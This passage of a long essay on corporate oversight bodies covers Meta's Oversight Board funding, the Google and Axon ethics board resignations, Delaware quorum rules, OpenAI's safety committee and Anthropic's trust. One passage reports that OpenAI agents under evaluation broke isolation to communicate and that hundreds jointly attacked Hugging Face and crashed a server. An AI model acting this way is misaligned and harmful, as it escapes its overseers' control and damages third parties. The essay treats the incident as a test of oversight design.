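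The trustees of Meta's trust can send Meta a financial report and recommend further funding, but under the trust agreement Meta may accept or reject the recommendation in its "sole and absolute discretion". Nobody is required by the agreement to add money, except that Meta must cover the managers' insurance premiums if the trust cannot. The bylaws promise upfront funding for at least six years, but if that period began when Meta set up the trust, it ended in October 2025, shortly before the year of the cuts.

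Promised money is also less secure than money already in the trust. When Engadget reported that Meta had paid only half of the 2028 funding, the trust protected only that half.

A large enough endowment would solve the problem, because the board could fund itself from the returns. If the trust could safely spend 4 per cent of its assets each year, it would need $750 million to provide $30 million annually. That is more than two and a half times the $280 million that Engadget reports. Having several funders would also reduce the power of each, as pooled payments to auditors are meant to do.

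The board has looked for other funders. Some AI companies have privately signalled openness to working with it, according to Engadget's source, but none has said so publicly. Board member Suzanne Nossel has argued that Anthropic's AI model Claude needs the kind of oversight the board gives Meta. Meta has long encouraged the board to find other funding, but work for other companies would require changes to the governing documents. The board began talks with Meta about this in autumn 2025, and by the following spring Meta had not said whether it would agree.

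Meta has some reason to hesitate, because board members have received confidential briefings on how it moderates content for five years, and the possible new clients include its rivals in AI. But Meta has agreed to similar changes before, when the trust funded a new organisation to mediate content disputes in Europe.

Platformer mentions that the trust could break with Meta and create a new entity to do similar work for other platforms. But the trustees need Meta's consent to form a new company or move money to another trust. Meta can therefore veto the board's main ways of operating without it, even though it can no longer take its money back.

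### Where the cases come from

Platformer's sources also said that Meta had been referring cases and policy questions to the board more slowly. The board still has work, because users can appeal to it too. According to Engadget, it receives millions of requests, and a committee of its members chooses which to take.

Some of the board's work does depend on Meta. The board can recommend changes to a policy when it decides a case, but it can give a separate opinion on a policy only if Meta asks for one. An expedited review, which takes at most 30 days, needs Meta's referral or consent. Users must go through Meta's appeals process before appealing to the board, and they cannot appeal about private messages or anything on WhatsApp. Meta also supplies the history of each case and can refuse to provide further information that it considers unnecessary for the decision.

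In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended Meta's fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. Meta had sometimes asked the board for advice on major policy changes but did not consult it about these. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies* reports that critics then asked what the board was for. Carozza replied that it was already working to address the new rules. The board sharply criticised the changes in public in April, when they had already been in force for months.

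Losing Meta's referrals would therefore mainly limit the board's ability to advise on future policy. The board could still correct individual mistakes for users who appealed.

### How good is the record?

The board published more than 200 decisions in just over five years. Meta must carry out each one within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The board also made more than 300 policy recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and according to MediaPost, Meta implemented about 75 per cent of them. In 2024, for example, Meta agreed to change how it labels AI-generated content after the board criticised its policy. Carozza credits Meta with accepting a level of independent scrutiny that other companies have not yet embraced. Defenders can also cite the board's criticism of Meta, its only funder, in April 2025.

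Engadget attributes the 75 per cent figure to the board and describes it as the share of recommendations that led Meta to agree to at least some changes, which is less than full implementation. The figure also counts a small clarification and an expensive reform equally. A board could raise its score by asking only for what the company was likely to accept, and one worried about its budget might be tempted to do so.

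Critics object to the board's narrow remit as well as its single funder. The board has made two hundred decisions in five years, about 40 a year, out of millions of requests. Each decision applies only to the post under review and identical posts in a similar context. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* says the board "exists at the whim of its creator" and argues that its decisions technically bind no one. The charter calls the decisions binding, but the trust agreement, which prevails over the charter, records only Meta's commitment that it intends to follow them.

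The critics are right about the board's future, since the rules do not require Meta to keep paying for it. The defenders have the better case on individual decisions. A panel can rule against Meta without any member losing a seat or a salary, and Meta would get bad publicity if it ignored the ruling. Meta also loses very little by removing or restoring one post. A board that could delay a profitable product would put the same protections to a much harder test.

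Platformer attributes Meta's cuts to shifting priorities and budget pressures, at a time when Meta was spending heavily on AI infrastructure and replacing human moderators with automated systems. The cuts came after the public criticism of 2025, but the timing does not show that they were a punishment. It is too early to say whether they have made members more cautious. Researchers could compare how often panels overruled Meta, and how demanding their recommendations were, before and after 2026, but they would have to allow for the change in the cases Meta referred.

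## Resignations from the ethics boards of Google and Axon

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, knew of no other ethics board at a technology company that could make binding decisions. The rest give advice, which the company can ignore. A boycott by board members has little effect because the company does not need the board's vote to go ahead. Members can still resign in public, as some did at Google in 2019 and at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, in 2022.

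### Google's council lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council at a conference in San Francisco (MIT Technology Review, 2019). Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) names the council's eight members. Five were academics, including the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a former diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a technology company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April, to discuss topics such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

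The outside council had no power over Google's products. According to 9to5Google (2019), groups inside the company, including a council of senior executives, handled the hardest cases, and the outside council would only "consider" them.

Most of the objections were to James. One staff group campaigned under the name Googlers Against Transphobia, and people who thought she would treat transgender people unfairly had an obvious reason not to want her advice on fairness. But Google had said it wanted diverse perspectives, and a council without conservatives would have left out a large part of the public. Schuett and colleagues mention a second controversial member without giving a name, probably Gibbens, an expert in unmanned systems whose company worked in energy and defence. Google had written its AI principles after a backlash against Project Maven, its work for the US Defense Department.

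By 1 April almost a thousand people had signed a letter against the council's makeup, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). The signers included Google staff, academics and people from other technology companies. Acquisti resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council. On 4 April Google closed the council, which had probably never met, and added a note to its announcement saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

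Acquisti's resignation alone could not have denied the council a quorum. With a quorum of five, four of the eight members would have had to stay away (8 − 5 + 1), and Google could have replaced him. The letter probably mattered more. Schuett and colleagues point out that employees who threaten to leave can put serious pressure on a company that struggles to find talent. MIT Technology Review wrote that Google hoped the council would help it avoid press scandals and employee protests. The council caused both within a week, so Google had little reason to keep it.

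The protesters got James off the council only because Google dismissed the whole council. No product was under review, so closing the council didn't stop or delay one. Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions", which left it free to choose the advisers and decide whether to name them.

### Axon's board votes against a Taser drone

Axon's AI ethics board lasted four years and had some success. The company set it up in 2018 to advise on new policing technology, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon chose the first members. Existing members suggested later ones, and the board ratified them.

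Some civil rights advocates refused Axon's invitation to join the board, in effect boycotting it before it began. About 40 organisations also told the board in a letter that live facial recognition on body cameras would be unethical. In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put facial recognition on its cameras, and Axon agreed. The board's members had therefore won something that the letter's signatories wanted, although the letter may have helped them. Jennifer Lynch, surveillance litigation director at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that signed the letter, later joined the board.

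In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board, over more than a year, narrowed its review to a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where getting close to someone would endanger an officer. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so police facing an armed person often use guns instead. The board then wrote the safeguards it would want, such as a lock that kept the Taser from firing until a supervisor approved.

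In May 2022 Axon's board voted eight to four against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. The four in favour thought the drone could save many lives in a country where police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year. The majority accepted that it might, but doubted that the safeguards would work across about 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality.

Later that month a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The following Tuesday, an Axon employee emailed the board's chair, Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, that the company would announce Taser drones as an answer to school shootings. Friedman called an emergency meeting that night. According to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022), the board had about 48 hours to respond. It had never evaluated using such drones in schools.

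Axon (2022) announced on 2 June that it had formally begun developing the drones. The board's members, including those who had supported the pilot, agreed on a statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable". Axon posted the statement on Twitter soon after its own announcement, according to TRT World's *US company offers Taser-armed drones to stop school shootings*.

Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, said that he wanted people to consider the idea before they forgot the pain of Uvalde, and that the company had not launched a product. Axon could therefore still keep its promise to discuss any ethically risky product with the board before launching it. But it had also promised to let the board discuss the pros and cons of a new technology while Axon was "considering" it. The board had not had that chance with drones in schools, so the members had good grounds for saying that Axon had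 broken its word.

### Nine of twelve resign

On 6 June nine members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that they had now lost faith in the company as a responsible partner.

Sources disagree about the size of Axon's board. Schuett and colleagues say that nine of eleven members resigned, but eleven was the board's size in 2019. The Policing Project's press release on the day of the resignations, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), describes a board of thirteen. In their report, the former members put the number at twelve, which matches the vote of eight to four.

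Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so if the membership had not changed, at least one of the nine who left must have voted for it. That person presumably objected to the schools plan or to Axon's treatment of the board. The nine were academics, researchers, lawyers and campaigners, so the board's two former police chiefs apparently stayed. According to Smith, the former chiefs had supported the drone. The resignations therefore removed all or nearly all of the drone's critics. If Axon had needed the board's approval and the quorum had been a majority of serving members, two of the three who remained could have met and approved the project.

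Axon paused the project at once. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported the pause on the day the members left. Friedman and colleagues attribute it to the resignations, but Axon had also received a wave of public criticism. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions. The members could fairly reply that Axon had made its announcement without waiting for those questions.

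### What Axon has done since

The old board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that its website had no public reports or operating principles. Axon had also apparently removed the old board's reports from its own site. The company still called the new council independent in a recent press release about police drones in Maryland.

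Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. By January 2023 Smith was trying to win over teachers and policymakers, according to Friedman and colleagues. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a noise as loud as a rifle. That September a spokesperson told The Markup that Axon was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale.

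In November 2026, Axon announced a further $1.2 billion investment in Skydio, whose drones often reach emergencies before police officers do. Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* reports that Axon will be the only company selling the drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. The announcement does not mention arming them. But if Axon returns to the Taser drone, it will have a large network of police drones to build on, and the nine members who resigned will no longer be on its board to object.

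### Resignation as a form of boycott

Members can boycott a meeting and return for the next one, but they can usually resign only once. Before 6 June, Axon had to consider whether its next decision would lead its critics on the board to resign. After they resigned, they could embarrass the company from outside, but it no longer had to tell them its plans.

Former members may also be unable to explain why they resigned. Axon's board members had signed non-disclosure agreements covering unreleased products, and Friedman and colleagues could publish their report on Project ION only because Axon had already made the idea public. If Axon had continued the project after the May vote without announcing it, members could have resigned but might not have been free to say why. Axon had agreed to let the board publish a report on that vote, but a company should not be able to decide whether members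 of its oversight board may give their reasons for leaving.

The damage to a company's reputation is hard to predict. Axon's share price rose when it announced the drones. Later the Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence, proposed that Axon stop developing them and complained that the company had not sought meaningful input from the board. Axon opposed the proposal and argued that drones and better handheld Tasers together might prevent up to 72 per cent of fatal police shootings. It did not share the analysis behind this figure with The Markup.

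Several things made the resignations at Axon effective. Three-quarters of the board left together four days after Axon announced the drone, while journalists were still writing about it. They objected to a single project that the public could easily understand. The drone was also only a concept, so Axon could pause it without recalling a product or disappointing customers. A company with a finished AI model and a launch date would lose much more by waiting, and its board's resignation might not stop the launch. When opposition members left Sri Lanka's committee on state companies, the committee carried on without them.

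At Google, a single resignation added to a protest already under way among the company's staff. But this kind of pressure is more effective at ending an advisory body than at improving it. Dissolving the council was the quickest way for Google to end the argument about who should sit on it.

The nine who resigned from Axon's board could have stayed and used their majority to publish criticism in the board's name. Smith said the board would still have a say on the drone. Staying would have kept their access to Axon's plans, but it would also have let the company claim to be consulting an ethics board whose advice it had just ignored. Resigning was reasonable after Axon broke its promise to consult them, although a public deadline for withdrawing the plan might have led to the same pause while letting them keep their seats.

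### Would a better design have helped?

Schuett and colleagues set out options for companies that want an ethics board, and warn that no single design suits them all. They say that a special committee with enough time and expertise should often choose the first members, and that the board will be more independent if it chooses later ones itself. Such a committee might have warned Google about the reaction to James's appointment, though it would still have had to decide whether the council needed a conservative. Axon came close to following their advice on later members, which produced a board willing to vote against the company, but Axon could then start again with a new council. They also advise that companies should not be able to remove members for their substantive decisions, though this does little to protect them if the company can replace the whole board.

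They suggest that the natural quorum is the number of members who could form a majority, which would be seven on a board of twelve. They warn that setting a quorum or voting threshold too high could bias a board towards inaction. The vote of eight to four would have passed under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. They also want boards to be able to hold urgent meetings without a request from the company, as Axon's board did within hours. None of these rules could have changed the outcome, because Axon was free to ignore the vote.

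Pay seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Schuett and colleagues think that unpaid service suits only boards with light duties, and that direct payment from the company can threaten independence. Axon paid members directly, at $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, or $15,000 in total. Some members refused the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Most had other careers, so they could afford to leave. This is some evidence that small payments do little harm, but it doesn't show how pay would affect full-time members who would lose a salary by resigning.

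Binding powers would have made the most difference at Axon. They would have made no difference at Google, because its council had nothing to decide. Schuett and colleagues explain that a company can sign a contract with an outside board that makes the board's decisions legally enforceable, though the company could still break the contract and pay damages. They expect boards with such powers to be more effective, but doubt that many companies would agree to create them.

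Smith gave a different reason for refusing. He said publicly that Axon had filled the board with people sceptical of the police because its customers were police, and that he would have to balance them with members who held the opposite view if the board had governing rights. This argument has some merit, since a company will choose more agreeable members if they can veto its products.

But it does not explain why the board got only 48 hours. Axon could have kept the final decision and still agreed not to announce or develop a risky product until the board had reviewed that particular use. The agreement would have to cover announcements, because Axon had no product to launch on 2 June and a veto over launches alone would not have applied.

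## OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust: overseers inside the developer

Axon could ignore its ethics board because the board only gave advice. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an overseer with legal power over the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Both companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets how many directors must attend a meeting unless the company has chosen its own number.

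### Delaware's default quorum

Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board has a quorum when a majority of the total number of directors attend. A company can set a higher threshold, or a lower one of at least a third. The default for a committee is a majority of the directors then serving on it, and the minimum is again a third. A corporation without shareholders, such as OpenAI's nonprofit parent, can set its board's quorum even lower.

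In Delaware, empty seats count when calculating a board's quorum, but not a committee's. The Court of Chancery applied the board rule to Farley, the only director left on Applied Energetics' three-seat board, who had issued himself 25 million shares and set himself a salary of $150,000 a year. It held that he could do neither, because one director is not a majority of three. Vacancies therefore do not lower a Delaware board's quorum, just as they do not lower the PCLOB's fixed quorum of three. But if a committee of three lost two members, the third would be a majority of those still serving and could meet alone.

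A board or committee can also act without a meeting, but only if every member consents in writing, so one member can block this by not responding. A company's bylaws may let the committee members who attend a meeting appoint another director to stand in for an absent or disqualified member, even if too few attend for a quorum. This rule makes it harder to boycott a committee, though the substitute has to come from the same board.

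Delaware rewrote its rules on conflicts of interest in 2025. When a company makes a deal with one of its directors, or with another firm in which a director has an interest, that director still counts towards the quorum. The directors can protect the deal from legal challenge over the conflict if they know the facts and a majority of the disinterested directors then serving approve it. If most of the board has an interest in the deal, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve it instead.

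Suppose three of a board's seven directors have a stake in a deal. They can count toward the quorum of four, but board approval protects the deal only if three of the four disinterested directors vote for it. If two of those four stay away, the board can still meet but cannot give the deal this protection. The company would then need the approval of disinterested shareholders, or would have to show that the deal was fair.

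These rules do little about the conflict that matters most at an AI developer, that of a director who expects a new model to raise the value of his shares. The rules do not treat this as a conflict, because a benefit that shareholders in general share is not a material interest. The Delaware Code also provides that nomination by someone with an interest in a deal is not, by itself, evidence that the director has an interest in it. If the board of a listed company has found a director independent under the stock exchange's rules, the law presumes that he is disinterested in deals to which he is not a party.

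### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In November 2023 a nonprofit board of six directors controlled OpenAI's business. On 17 November four of them dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him from the board, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chair, and he left the company that day. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

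Under the default rule, a board of six has a quorum of four, so the four directors other than Altman and Brockman could meet and decide by themselves. Altman and Brockman could not have blocked a quorum by staying away, because that would have taken three absentees (6 − 4 + 1). The outside directors held no shares in OpenAI, and no investor had the power to dismiss them. Altman nevertheless returned as chief executive within five days.

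More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Many were loyal to him, but they also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power. It had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, which made the employees' threat credible. If the directors had stood by their decision, they might have been left in control of a company with hardly any staff.

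Sutskever regretted his vote and signed the letter too. If the board still had six seats after Altman and Brockman left it, a quorum required all four remaining directors, so Sutskever alone could have stopped a meeting by staying away. If the board had reduced its size to four, the other three could have met without him. After negotiations, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board. Altman returned to it the following March.

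Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors kept their plan secret because he would have tried to undermine it. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and criticised the directors for acting hastily and without warning important stakeholders.

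Both accounts may be right. Secrecy kept Altman from interfering with the vote, but it also meant the directors had not made their case to the employees and investors the company depended on. No quorum rule could have solved this problem. The directors were fairly independent, but they needed the cooperation of people who stood to lose a great deal if Altman left.

### The Safety and Security Committee

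OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. In September it made the committee independent of management, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. The other three members were D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

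In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had been reviewing the plan because OpenAI's parent is a charity. They agreed not to object in return for a set of undertakings, which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Several concern the committee:

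- It remains part of the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release, even if the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information that the company's directors regularly get.
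- The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing role, according to Fortune (2025).

The nonprofit also has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. But the two boards have the same members apart from Kolter, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring. So the nonprofit's directors would mostly be removing themselves. If the committee still has the four members that OpenAI named in 2024, three of them also help run the company they oversee. The default quorum for a committee of four is three, so Kolter could not hold a meeting without at least two of them.

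OpenAI's answer to this is that, on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A person who sits on both boards therefore has the same legal duty on each when the subject is safety. This is a real protection, and the critics regard it as the most important of the undertakings. However, Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security issue. If directors treat a launch date as an ordinary business question, they can take shareholders' interests into account.

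The undertakings also gave OpenAI a year to have at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter who does not sit on the company's board. By September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not designated one. It had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. OpenAI's directors must also attend annual training on their duties to the two boards, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

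The nonprofit also depends on the company financially. Its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered the company's value would leave the nonprofit with less to give away. The company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

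OpenAI does not appear to have published the committee's quorum or its recusal rules. The memorandum with California contains neither, but it refers to a written decision by the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024, that sets out the committee's powers. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not released that decision. Nor has it released the contract that gives the committee its approval right or the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

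Without the contract, it is also hard to tell who would benefit from a boycott, because the memorandum gives the committee an approval right in one paragraph and a power to halt releases in another. Two absent members out of four could hold up a model if its release needs the committee's approval, but their absence would let the release go ahead if the committee has to order a halt.

### What the committee did in 2026

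The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter himself. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain finds this encouraging but notes that he did not explain when or why the committee had stepped in. The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

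A harder test came that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to realise that its own agents were responsible.

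A power to block releases would not have prevented this, because the agents did their damage during testing. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked for a pause in June if somebody had told it what was happening. It is unclear whether anybody did. Kolter has a right to the information the board regularly receives, but this does not help if managers have not told the board either.

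OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. OpenAI also paused some training and evaluation of its next model, Astra, as the model approached the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In August it announced new safeguards and took steps to slow training, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain describes these as decisions by the company and does not report whether the committee ordered them, approved them or learned of them afterwards.

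The same uncertainty surrounds GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model that OpenAI decided in September not to release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, but does not mention the committee. The committee may still have played a part, since by Kolter's account it often causes delays simply by asking questions. OpenAI's staff may also have stopped the model before the committee had to consider it, as a company with a strong overseer should.

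Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. The question was about research, so his answer may not reflect his view of the committee. Still, it was an odd way for the chair to describe a nonprofit that can halt the company's releases.

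In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the critics called the arrangement a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, which would have removed the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Their main complaint in 2026 is that outsiders cannot tell how well the arrangement works. OpenAI could address much of this complaint by publishing the contract and a dated list of the committee's interventions.

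### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form makes directors accountable only to shareholders. The company created the trust to make them accountable to others as well. The trust has five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, the trust holds Class T shares that let it elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. The shares carry no right to profits and generally no other votes. In May 2025, the trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board, as Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reports.

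The trustees cannot halt a release themselves, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they would have to replace enough of those directors to change the majority, and the new board would have to meet and order managers to halt the release before the launch date. The new directors might then face the same opposition from staff and investors that OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

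If the trustees do nothing, the existing directors stay in office, because under Delaware law directors serve until they resign, are removed or are replaced. Anthropic can meanwhile keep releasing models. But directors elected by the trust will hold more than half the seats, so under the default quorum they could stop any board meeting by staying away together, which the remaining directors could not do.

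The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of a committee's members. With only two members, both must attend, so either man can stop the committee from acting by missing a meeting. Anthropic could avoid this by adding a third member or adopting the bylaw on substitutes.

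### Who the trustees are and who chooses them

When Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, it said that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company and that trustees have no financial stake in it. When it introduced the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Because trustees elect their successors, it is difficult for Anthropic to fill the trust with allies, though consultation lets it object to a candidate. Trustees who disagree with their colleagues may also depend on them for another term.

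The cover of the prospectus describes the trustees as financially disinterested but does not give their pay or its source. If Anthropic pays them and can change the amount, they depend on it for money even without a stake in the company.

The trust has had trouble filling seats. By the end of May 2024, two of its first five trustees had left and nobody had replaced them, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The two who left were its experts on AI safety. Paul Christiano had joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Jason Matheny had resigned months earlier because of a potential conflict of interest, or the appearance of one. If quorum was a majority of the five seats, all three remaining trustees had to attend every meeting.

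If Matheny's conflict concerned Anthropic as a whole, recusal would not have worked well, so he was probably right to leave. But a trust that loses a member for this reason needs a deadline for replacing that member, like the 90 days in Meta's trust agreement.

The trust is back to five members. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, still thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. It makes some sense to have trustees who know about law and institutions, since their main job is to choose directors. But they also have to recognise when a director is wrong about a dangerous model, and for that they need either technical knowledge or advisers who do not work for Anthropic.

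### Overruling the trust

A supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a kind of failsafe and sets out two other ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees can agree on a change with the shareholders, or with the directors if the trust has not yet gained the power to elect a majority of the board.

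Some check like this is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise run the company badly for decades. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the concern that investors could use the check to abolish the trust just when it got in their way. The post quotes a report that Amazon and Google own no voting shares, so they would not count towards the supermajority. This keeps two powerful business partners out of the decision, but it also means fewer investors would have to agree.

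The stock market listing changes who can overrule the trust. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. Under the prospectus, a company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the founders decides how to vote this share. Four people can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' holdings, totalling about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options.

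Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the company's own managers and staff will be able to overrule its overseers. The 2023 failsafe relied on investors, who might at least have disagreed with management. However, outside investors cannot abolish the trust by themselves, because nobody can assemble a supermajority without the founders, who hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

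Anthropic defends this arrangement by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have also pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity. People who trust them more than the stock market may welcome their control. But the trust was meant to make the company's leaders accountable to somebody else, and this is harder if those leaders hold half the votes and may be able to rewrite the trust's powers with their employees' help.

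The founders' control may not last. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. The founders' and employees' special shares then disappear. At least five of the seven founders would have to leave for this to happen.

The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to The Standard. This would protect the company from a hostile takeover, but it could also weaken the trust. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders can remove directors on such a board only for cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Unless Anthropic's charter exempts the trust, the trustees might have to wait for two annual elections to replace enough directors to change a decision.

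The listing also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of its directors. Anthropic is therefore exempt from having an independent nominating committee, and it is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust exists to make the board more independent of management, so it is awkward that its power to elect directors allows an executive to help with nominations.

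### The two overseers compared

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | The nonprofit's board | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Who can remove them? | Presumably the nonprofit's board | Fellow trustees at the end of a term, under the 2023 rules |
| Who pays? | The company supplies staff and resources, and the nonprofit owns a large stake in it | Trustees have no stake; the prospectus cover does not give their pay |
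| What is its quorum? | Apparently unpublished; by default, a majority of serving members | Not given on the prospectus cover |
| What happens if it does not act? | Unclear without the contract | Directors stay in office and the company can release models |

OpenAI's committee is better placed to stop a particular model, because it can do so in one meeting and is backed by an undertaking to two attorneys general. California's agreement also lets either party take a dispute to court. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company they oversee, since they do not sit on its board or own its shares. But their power takes effect more slowly, and they may need months to learn that the directors they chose are not listening to them.

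A sensible design would combine the committee's power with the trustees' independence. Anthropic could give its trustees the right to delay a release for a few weeks while they consider replacing directors. OpenAI could fill most of its committee's seats with people who do not sit on the company's board. Neither change would require new law, but each would reduce the company's control over its launch dates.

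### How rare such bodies are

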